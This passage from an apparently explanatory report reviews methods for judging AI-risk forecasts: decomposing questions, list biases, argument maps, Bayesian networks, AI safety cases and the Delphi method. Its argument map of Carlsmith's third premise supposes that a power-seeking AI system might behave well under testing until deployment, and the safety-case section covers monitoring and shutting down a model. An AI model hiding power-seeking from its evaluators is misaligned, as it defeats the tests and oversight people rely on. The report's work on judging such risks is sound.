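The typical error is the square root of 16.5, or about 4.1 points, so splitting removes about a fifth of the error. But this benefit depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities. If the claim has a 95% chance when the event happens and 5% when it does not, the last term rises to 20.25 and the typical error to 5.7 points, which is worse than asking directly. The event then almost decides the claim, so any error about the event carries over almost fully into the answer. McCaslin and colleagues use conditional trees to find this kind of event, because it teaches forecasters the most. An event that helps explain why people disagree can therefore be a poor choice for reducing random error.

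When premises are multiplied together, independent errors partly cancel, while errors in the same direction compound. If each of Carlsmith's answers to his six premises were independently off by 5 percentage points, the product of 5.1% would typically be off by about 1.1 points. Raising all six answers by 5 points would give 8.4%, and lowering them all by 5 points would give 3.0%. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review chapter by MacGregor, also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

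One reason to use a different judge for each premise is that a single pessimistic reviewer may lean the same way on all six, while six people from different fields are less likely to share a temperament. But separate judges will not help if they all belong to the same one of the two camps that Field found among AI experts. Splitting also does not correct a misunderstanding that a judge would repeat every time.

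The number of parts also matters. Earlier analyses assumed that people judge each part equally precisely however many parts there are. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) calls this assumption unreasonable and, for some of the quantities involved, mathematically impossible. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in still others helps only near a particular number of parts.

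### How a list changes the answers

The experiments described so far took the list of parts as given, but the list itself can distort judgment. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with the diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Participants saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each one caused. One group saw six causes and a category for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six causes, plus the same catch-all category.

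In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), the three researchers report that people who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". One shortened diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so that category should have risen to 46.8%. It only about doubled, and people attributed most of the missing share to the causes still shown. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

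The instructions had already told participants that the list was probably incomplete, so that kind of warning is not enough to make people account for missing branches. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still did not adjust fully.

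Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes that a fault tree omits. People may fail to think of causes that are not in front of them, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or they may trust the diagram to include everything important. The first was a broad threat to such estimates, and the second made the problem worse. Reviewers of an AI forecast who receive a list of routes to catastrophe will therefore probably give too little weight to the routes it omits. Asking them to write down routes before they see the list might help, since the main difficulty is thinking of them.

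Tversky and Koehler explained a wider set of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

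Listing the specific ways something could happen usually adds support for it. Suppose a judge's support is 2 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 8 for "AI does not cause a catastrophe", which makes the judged probability of catastrophe 2/10, or 20%. If the question names misuse, accidents and loss of control, support for catastrophe might rise to 3.5, and its probability to 3.5/11.5, or 30%. If the question instead lists ways things could go well, support for no catastrophe might rise to 12, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 2/14, or 14%. In each case the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe still add up to 100%, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem.

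Participants might take a detailed list as a hint from the researcher. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people for the last digit of their phone number, then asked them to estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit couldn't be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which is a reason to ask "in how many cases out of 100?" when a premise allows it.

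In a related effect called partition dependence, people tend to start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. The equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. Fischhoff and colleagues saw this in their diagrams, where people gave a cause a larger share when it was shown as two branches. The same could happen in a survey about when some AI system will arrive. Answers will probably lean earlier if the survey offers three periods before 2040 and one after than if it offers one before and three after.

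### Recent reviews and tests on language models

Few people have tested splitting on forecasts since the 1990s. In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the blogger niplav looked for experiments on multiplying conditional probabilities and found almost nothing that applied. Lawrence and colleagues, whose 2006 review niplav quotes, found only a few comparisons with a control group in 25 years of forecasting research. Two of those favoured splitting, but both concerned time series. In one, forecasters did better by estimating the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. The review also repeats a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the number of questions tires people.

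The post does not discuss the 1988 and 1996 probability experiments, but their results conflict, so including them would not have made the evidence strong. One commenter thought that sports forecasting supports splitting, since a team's chance of winning the World Cup depends on its chances in each match. But forecasters can estimate those chances from thousands of earlier matches, and AI forecasts have no comparable record. Another commenter objected that people who split a question probably also think about it for longer, so any gain might come from the extra effort.

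In a later test, niplav (2024) gave GPT-4 100 questions from Metaculus that had resolved after its training data ended. One prompt asked only for a probability, and the other asked for a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, a conditional probability for each, and the product of those probabilities. The score was the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. The direct forecasts scored −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206. If the logarithms are natural, these scores are equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 64% and an 81% chance, respectively, on every question.

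niplav had given a 75% chance to the opposite result, and revised this view afterwards. But the comparison has the confound the commenter described, because only the prompt for multiplying let GPT-4 write out any reasoning. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that simply telling the model to think step by step would do better still. The choice of questions may also have helped. About 70% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve as "no", so a method that pushes probabilities towards zero can score well on them even if it has no other merit.

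Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, ran a larger test at the company FutureSearch with 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a certain drug by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions per question, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. Adding the subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers resampled the questions to see how much depended on chance, the version with subquestions had the better score in 94.4% of the samples.

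The subquestions brought extra research, most of it done two days after the original research, so the test cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of having more information. Gemini 3 Pro also read the answers to the subquestions and judged the main question as a whole, rather than multiplying probabilities. The whole gain came from calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not got worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

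Splitting can help language models on other tasks. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding about two generated subquestions to each mathematics problem improved a model's results. But those subquestions pointed towards a method for solving the problem, and forecasting questions seldom have such a method.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested models on questions that require several facts in sequence. Splitting the questions improved accuracy less in the strongest models than in weaker ones. But disagreement between a model's direct and split answers was a good sign that it had made a mistake. If the same holds for people, it is worth asking reviewers for an overall probability as well as one for each premise, as Open Philanthropy did with Carlsmith's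 report, and questioning them when the overall probability is far from the one their premises imply.

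## Argument mapping

Most experiments on splitting forecasts used simple structures that multiply the parts together or average two conditional judgments. An argument about AI also contains objections, replies, separate reasons for the same claim, and unstated assumptions. An argument map puts all of these in one diagram, so organisers can see what there is to judge before they send anything to a specialist.

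### Drawing a map

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe the argument-mapping conventions they taught their students. The conclusion goes at the top, and every claim gets its own box. Supporting claims go below it, under a green bracket labelled "because", and objections go under a red bracket labelled "however". Two claims share a bracket if each needs the other to support the conclusion, and get separate brackets if either would support it alone. A dashed border marks an assumption that the argument needs but the text leaves out. Any claim can have its own reasons and objections below it.

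Carlsmith's third premise makes a good example. A map of his main points for and against it might look like this:

The conclusion is that APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.

- Because:
  - 1a. Developers select systems by measured behaviour and do not directly control their objectives.
  - 1b. (Unstated) A system with the wrong objectives can score as well on those measurements as one with the right objectives.
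  - 1c. (Unstated) Many wrong objectives would lead a system to seek power.
- However:
  - 2a. Testing may expose the dangerous systems.
  - 2b. (Unstated) A system that would seek power after deployment would also show it under test.
    - However: 2c. (Unstated) A system that understands what power would let it do might behave well until deployment.
- However:
  - 3a. Fifty years is a long time to make progress.
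  - 3b. (Unstated) Research on controlling AI systems will keep up with research on making them more powerful.

In his full text, Carlsmith defends some of the unstated claims, but a reviewer who has only his main points would have to supply them. The map also helps with choosing judges. A machine learning engineer can judge 1a, and someone who designs tests for AI models can judge 2b. Claim 3b compares the speed of two kinds of research, which both of them may know little about.

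The brackets show how much depends on each answer. Claims 1a, 1b and 1c support the premise only when taken together, so a reviewer who rejects 1c removes the whole positive case for it. A reviewer who rejects 3b removes one objection, which makes the premise more likely.

### From a map to a Bayesian network

An argument map shows which claims bear on which others, and a Bayesian network uses probabilities to show how strongly. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, define a Bayesian network as a diagram whose nodes are uncertain variables and whose arrows show direct probabilistic dependence and never form a loop. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its values for each combination of values that its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) can take.

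Suppose premise 3 has two yes-or-no parent questions: whether tests will reveal hidden power-seeking and whether control research will keep pace. Its table then needs four probabilities, one for each combination of answers. The ones below are invented.

| Tests reveal power-seeking | Control research keeps pace | Probability of premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
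| No | No | 70% |

If the chance of a "yes" is 50% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the two are independent, the four rows have weights of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. The probability of premise 3 is then 1 + 12 + 6 + 21 = 40%, which matches Carlsmith's figure. The network can also show how the answer to one question would change this estimate. The probability would fall to 26% if tests revealed power-seeking and rise to 54% if they did not.

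A third yes-or-no parent would double the table to eight rows, because each existing combination could occur with the new answer "yes" or "no". A node with *k* such parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so five parents need 32 and ten need 1,024. No specialist will give 1,024 careful answers, so modellers leave out weak dependencies or assume a simple rule for combining the parents. One common rule, the noisy-OR, treats each parent as a separate possible cause with its own chance of producing the event, so ten parents need about ten numbers. But someone then has to judge whether the causes act separately.

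A premise's table doubles in size with each earlier premise it depends on, so if each of Carlsmith's six premises depends on all the earlier ones, the full tables have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 entries. Carlsmith used only six of these, the one for each premise in which all the earlier premises are true. The other 57 cover cases where an earlier premise is false, including any route to catastrophe that skips a stage.

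Turning a map into a network can mean reversing arrows as well as adding numbers. A map's arrows run from evidence to the claim it supports, while a causal network's arrows run from cause to evidence. Korb and colleagues use the example of a wet lawn, which might be due to rain or a sprinkler. Suppose rain has a 30% chance and the sprinkler an independent 20% chance, and either one always wets the lawn. The lawn is then wet 44% of the time, and seeing it wet raises the probability of the sprinkler to 20/44, or 45%. Learning that it rained lowers that probability back to 20%, because the rain already explains the wet lawn. People find this adjustment difficult. A network makes it automatically, but a map that lists the wet lawn as a reason to believe the sprinkler was on does not.

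### Trials in teaching

Most of the experimental evidence on mapping comes from studies of teaching students to reason. Researchers usually report the results as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Korb and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, which found that a one-semester course using argument maps raised critical-thinking scores more than other courses did, by a *d* of at best about 0.6.

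Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on argument mapping between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped arguments from published philosophy papers, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and got individual feedback. They were compared with 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to join the seminar. Both groups took logical reasoning sections from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of term. The seminar students' scores rose by 2.6 questions and the comparison group's by about half a question (*d* = 0.71). On an essay assignment that the seminar shared with a lecture course, a marker who did not know who had written each essay gave the seminar students higher scores (*d* = 0.87), although only 15 of the essays were theirs.

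The students were not randomly assigned to groups. The comparison students also got no special training in argument analysis, so the gains may have come more from weekly practice and feedback than from the diagrams, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of test also matters, since in other recent studies of mapping the effect on LSAT questions was about a third of the effect on a popular critical-thinking test.

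The LSAT result is still relevant to the mapping step, because a mapper has to find an argument's structure and notice what it assumes. But unlike the answer to an LSAT question, the probability of premise 3 doesn't follow from the text.

### CREATE, BARD and SWARM

The largest effort to test such methods on professional work was CREATE, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It funded four university teams to build software that would help groups of analysts reason better. IARPA's targets for the improvement in reasoning rose from *d* = 0.25 in the first phase to 1.0 in the third. IARPA also planned its own trial of all four systems, but relied on volunteers who received little compensation. So many dropped out that it stopped the trial without any useful data. The remaining evidence comes from the teams that built the systems.

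BARD, from Monash University in Australia, is the closest of these to a procedure for judging AI forecasts. *BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes it as a combination of Bayesian networks, Delphi-style group work and short online courses. Each member chooses variables, draws arrows between them, enters probabilities and tests the model. At each step, members must publish their own work before seeing anyone else's. The group then writes a report.

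Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to use BARD in 25 teams of six to nine or to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned to calculate the answers with pen and paper. Over five weeks, participants worked on three reasoning problems, two of them in two parts. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations that a good justification should include.

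| Problem | Points available | Average, working alone | Average, BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The effect sizes for the three problems were 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4, measured by Glass' Δ, a variant of Cohen's *d* that divides by the standard deviation of the comparison group alone. These are very large effects, but the study compared teams using BARD with individuals using ordinary software, so it can't show how much the networks contributed. BARD's report template also reminded users to include things that people often leave out. About half of the participants in each group had dropped out by the last week.

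An earlier experiment by the same project, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gives better evidence on the networks themselves. Individuals who built networks alone earned 48% of the available points, against 32% for individuals with a word processor and general advice on reasoning (Δ = 0.8). In another experiment, people who saw others' network structures and then revised their own made medium to very large improvements.

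All of BARD's test problems stated the probabilities that participants needed, so that each problem would have a correct answer. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator because it works out what a person's beliefs imply but doesn't check the beliefs. They name estimating probabilities as a priority for future tests. For an AI forecast, estimation is the hard part. BARD's results suggest that a team could correctly combine the specialists' answers, including answers that depend on each other, but they aren't evidence that the answers would be accurate.

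SWARM, a platform from the University of Melbourne, offers reasoning tools but does not require its users to draw argument maps. According to Hunt Lab's *The SWARM Platform*, team members develop competing analyses of a problem, improve them and vote for the best, a technique called "Contending Analyses". In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their usual methods (*d* = 1.37). This is the strongest result from professional analysts, but it is better evidence for online collaboration than for mapping.

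IARPA took only SWARM into the second phase, and CREATE ended in February 2020 without a third. In the following months, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM to write a report on ways to relax COVID-19 restrictions, which they delivered to the health minister after three weeks. So people from many fields can work quickly on one argument this way. But after trying SWARM in an Australian government workplace and in a larger competition, Wright (2020) concluded in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* that technical and cultural obstacles hindered its everyday use.

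None of these results shows whether argument mapping makes forecasts more accurate. The trials scored LSAT answers, essays, solutions to invented problems and the quality of reasoning in reports. Clearer reasoning may well improve forecasts, but a team that reasons clearly can still start from a bad estimate.

### Mapping the debate about AI risk

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a research collaboration's attempt to map the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The map builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the debate's "cruxes", the questions on which people's conclusions depend. Drawing on the literature and conversations with experts, the team mapped several connected debates, including how AI might reach human level, how suddenly it might then improve, whether trained systems might develop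 goals of their own, and how much various kinds of safety research would help.

The team planned to make a qualitative map first, then collect probabilities from experts and turn the map into a quantitative model. When the team introduced the project in 2021, the second part was still mostly a plan. The 2022 report presents initial software that can take probability estimates, and a demonstration of it included Carlsmith's argument. This is well short of a forecast calculated from specialists' answers.

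A map like this can locate a disagreement even without numbers. Two people who give 1% and 50% for catastrophe can go through it node by node until they find the first claim on which they differ. Carlsmith and Soares could make a similar comparison because both had given figures for the same three premises, and they disagreed most about the last (20% against 95%). Such examples show that the method is possible, but not how often a map leads people to agree.

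Drawing the map takes a lot of work. The preface to a later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, calls the MTAIR team's modelling "arduously manual". The thesis uses language models instead, and demonstrates the method on Carlsmith's argument. The models first convert a written argument into a hierarchy of claims, then add probabilities to make a Bayesian network. This could make maps much easier to draw, and to redraw when an argument changes, but the probabilities still come from the text or the model, so specialists would have to judge them afterwards.

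### Safety cases

Companies that build aircraft, cars and other dangerous machines often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It starts from a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader should be in such a claim. They added hypothetical details to part of a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

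One claim in their example is that the developer would take the AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Three smaller claims support it:

1. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within five days of that.
3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that it is no longer safe.

These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so Barrett and colleagues state this as a separate claim. They also attach doubts, which they call defeaters. For example, a successful shutdown drill may prove little if managers would ignore the protocol under commercial pressure.

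Some of the lowest claims need no forecasting. A claim that a model scored below a certain baseline on a test has a probability of 1 if the test result shows it. Other claims are about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. For these, Barrett and colleagues propose a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. Their version had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini with 40 assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw the group's answers, and answered again, repeating this until the answers were close together or five rounds had passed. The final probability was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

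On 100 resolved Metaculus questions, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though calibration alone does not show that it can tell likely events from unlikely ones. When the panel judged eight doubts about the cyber template, it put seven of them between 62% and 73%, although the doubts ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but fifty copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The weighting also favours a copy whose estimates never change, whether or not they are right.

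Barrett and colleagues next combine the probabilities using two rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. One rule multiplies the probabilities. The other, the sum of doubts, adds the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100%. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three claims above, the product is 43%, and the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of 30%. After including the assumptions that link the claims to each other and to the evidence, the product falls to about 20% and the sum of doubts to zero.

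Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product needs it. Summing the doubts gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related. The claims in this example are probably related, because the same staff and budget would support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If the three tend to succeed or fail together, the product is too low.

For the whole fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more probabilities, so each would have to be even higher. Writing down a hidden assumption also lowers the total, so a careful case can look worse than a careless one that depends on the same assumption without mentioning it. Separate lines of argument for the same claim would help, because only one has to hold.

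Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work is needed. Practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

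Searching for doubts has a better record than the arithmetic. Developers have an interest in finding their own system safe, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team look for holes first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they did not expect the system to be safe.

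Argument maps need upkeep. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt about any claim leaves every claim above it in the tree unsupported, and new doubts can appear after deployment. Barrett and colleagues also expect arguments from inability to stop working as models become more capable. Developers would then have to argue that they can control a dangerous model or that it is trustworthy, and either argument would need a new tree with new claims for specialists to judge.

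## The Delphi method

An argument map can show which claims need a specialist's judgment, but someone still has to collect the judgments. In the Delphi method, one of the oldest procedures for collecting them, specialists answer anonymously over repeated rounds. Dalkey (1968) explains in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, so the specialists don't have to agree on a joint answer.

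### The procedure

1. The organisers choose a panel. They may go by reputation among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information, or the candidates' own ratings of their competence.
2. Each panellist answers a questionnaire privately and, in a well-run study, gives reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, usually by the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. They attach the reasons without names.
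4. The panellists answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, the organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend the answer or reconsider it.
5. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers settle. Waiting for agreement is riskier, because a panel can settle into two camps, and readers should know if it has.
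6. The organisers report the final median and quartiles, preferably with the minority's reasons.

Suppose seven machine learning researchers judge Carlsmith's third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. The figures are invented.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 40% |
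| E | 45% | 45% |
| F | 70% | 55% |
| G | 90% | 60% |

After round 1 the median is 40% and the quartiles are 20% and 70%. A and G are outside the middle half, so the organisers ask both to explain. A writes that testing will expose the dangerous systems, and G writes that a system could behave well until deployment. After reading these reasons, A stays at 10% and G comes down to 60%. The median is still 40%, but the quartiles are now 25% and 55%, so the range between them has shrunk from 50 points to 30. G may have learned something from A or may have disliked being the odd one out, and the figures would be the same in either case.

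### From RAND to the 1964 forecast

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is the early account. (Helmer is the Helmer-Hirschberg of the 1967 paper.) heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the experiment, in which seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and after several rounds the range was 167 to 360. The panel consisted of four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how much damage buildings can withstand, but every member judged the whole question.

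Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, instead divided the work among six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They asked about developments up to fifty years ahead. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 responses per round.

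The science panel first listed 49 inventions that it thought the world needed and could achieve within fifty years. In the second round, members spread their probability for each item over a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave the item an even chance of happening. In later rounds, Gordon and Helmer showed the panel where it agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They also reworded items that members seemed to be interpreting differently.

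This was close to what the introduction called a divided review, and it had the problem such a review would have with a chain of premises. The science panel expected synthetic protein within about 40 years and large-scale ocean farming after that. The automation panel did not expect a worldwide system for distributing such resources until well into the twenty-first century. The population panel's median forecast was that growth would level off without famine. Gordon and Helmer noticed the tension between these forecasts only when they compared the results, and wondered whether the population panel would have stayed so optimistic after another round or two. They had sent every respondent copies of all six questionnaires, but this did not make the panels' assumptions consistent.

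### What came true

The table compares some of the panels' final forecasts with what happened. Each forecast date is the panel's median estimate of when the development would have a 50% chance of having happened, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Forecast | Panel | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | Space | 1968 (1967–1970) | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe from 1969 |
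| Cheap, effective birth control, such as a pill | Science | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 and was in wide use by 1970 |
| Wide acceptance of drugs that change personality | Science | 1983 (1980–2000) | Antidepressants spread from the late 1980s, but as treatments for illness |
| Controlled fusion power | Science | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station runs on fusion |
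| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 (1984–2000) | Machines able to read and answer such tests arrived in the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | Science | 1994 (1983–2000) | Vaccines still target particular diseases |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | Science | 2000 (1990–2010) | Doctors reported the first clear successes of gene therapy in 2000 |

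If a panel is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes should fall between its quartiles. Seven items picked because they are easy to check are not enough to measure that, but they suggest a pattern. The panels did well on technologies that already existed or were nearly ready, and on gene therapy, where the science panel was very accurate 36 years ahead. Most of the misses were developments that the panels expected decades too early.

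The automation panel made the same mistake with other items. It expected automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce by the end of the 1970s, but employment in American offices and services was growing then. It also expected machines to translate languages with correct grammar by that time, but they did not do so reliably until the 2010s. A third of the panel thought social upheaval would accompany automation, while most members expected countermeasures to prevent the worst.

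The population forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The median forecast was 4.3 billion people for 1984 and 5.1 billion for 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion.

The space forecasts show what can happen when specialists judge a question that is partly outside their field. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. They attributed the panel's very narrow ranges for the next 15 years to the firm timetable that its members expected to keep. But the Apollo landings ended in 1972, after the US government cut the programme's budget. Spaceflight specialists could judge whether the rockets would work, but the dates also depended on politicians' willingness to fund the missions. An AI forecast has the same weakness if engineers alone judge when firms will deploy a system.

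Japan's Science and Technology Agency ran its first Delphi survey in 1970–71, asking thousands of experts about several hundred possible developments, and the government has repeated the exercise about every five years. Some twenty years later, official evaluators judged that roughly two-thirds of the topics in the earliest surveys had been realised at least in part, but only about three in ten fully. A topic realised ten years late counted the same as one realised on time, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the predicted dates were. The evaluators also had wide discretion over what counted as "partly realised".

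### Sackman's critique and the experiments

RAND itself published the harshest criticism of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies against professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He concluded that the method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that governments and companies drop it until experiments had validated it. He objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues, and organisers who presented the result of group suggestion as real agreement. His main objection was that hardly anyone had checked the answers against an independent measure of the truth.

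Some of this criticism was hard to dispute, since Gordon and Helmer had admitted that perhaps a majority of their own questions were ambiguous. Sackman also cited evidence that experts and laypeople often give indistinguishable answers. If that holds for a premise, finding specialists to judge it has no benefit. But he did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques, and he acknowledged that his conclusion about most Delphi studies was "suggested, but not proven".

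Among the replies in 1975, Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many studies had been poor but argued that they did not discredit the method itself. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a way of drawing out considered judgment where data could not settle a question. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, similarly argued that long-range forecasts are often wrong but can still help planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. These are reasons to value the exercise, but they do not show whether a panel's final answers are more accurate than its first ones.

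*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports controlled experiments in which groups of students answered questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. Anonymous feedback improved the group's answer more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that met and talked freely in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

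The experiments favour Delphi over surveys and meetings, but they are much weaker evidence about AI forecasts. Most of them used students, general-knowledge questions or short-term forecasts, and feedback much less detailed than the reasons and counterarguments Helmer had in mind. In many of them the participants also knew about equally little, so they had little specialist knowledge to share.

### When agreement means something

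Gordon and Helmer measured how far opinions converged on the questions they repeated. The range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This is weak evidence of learning, because a panel could converge that much without anyone learning anything about the subject. If every panellist moved three-eighths of the way towards the median simply because it was the median, the median would stay where it was and the range would shrink to exactly five-eighths of its original width.

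The question about intelligent machines shows how misleading a narrow range can be. It was originally about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, but the organisers replaced this with a machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests. In the third round, the median was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added a note explaining that "comprehend" meant being able to answer printed questions, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000, so the range shrank from 40 years to 16. Such machines arrived in the 2020s, within the third-round range but two decades after the end of the final one.

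Rewording a question can also change the answers. The median date for personality drugs went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 as the organisers clarified what they were asking. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of this came from the wording, because the panel's membership was changing too. Events can have a similar effect. Between June 1963 and January 1964, members of the war panel who answered both times cut their estimates of the chance of a major war within ten years, typically by a fifth, and none raised them. Gordon and Helmer attributed the drop to world events during those seven months.

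Convergence reflects information when panellists start with different evidence and share it in the reasons they give, and when the less informed move further than the well informed. If the well informed instead give way to a confident majority, the range narrows around a worse answer. Anonymity keeps rank and oratory from swaying panellists, but Gordon and Helmer conceded that showing people the group's range still exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". They also regretted not pressing the minority harder for its reasons, and thought another round would have been worthwhile.

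In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts less after reading others' reasons than after seeing only the group's figures, but their changes were more often improvements. Organisers can therefore show the reasons before the median and ask anyone who changes an answer which reason prompted it. In the IDEA protocol, a form of structured expert elicitation, panellists also discuss their reasons between two private estimates. None of these steps helps if the panellists have no separate evidence to share, as with the fifty copies of one language model that Barrett and colleagues used.

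### A panel of 272 experts on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent use of Delphi on AI. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and again assuming they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' written reasons and, for at least some questions, an AI-written summary of those reasons.

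The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

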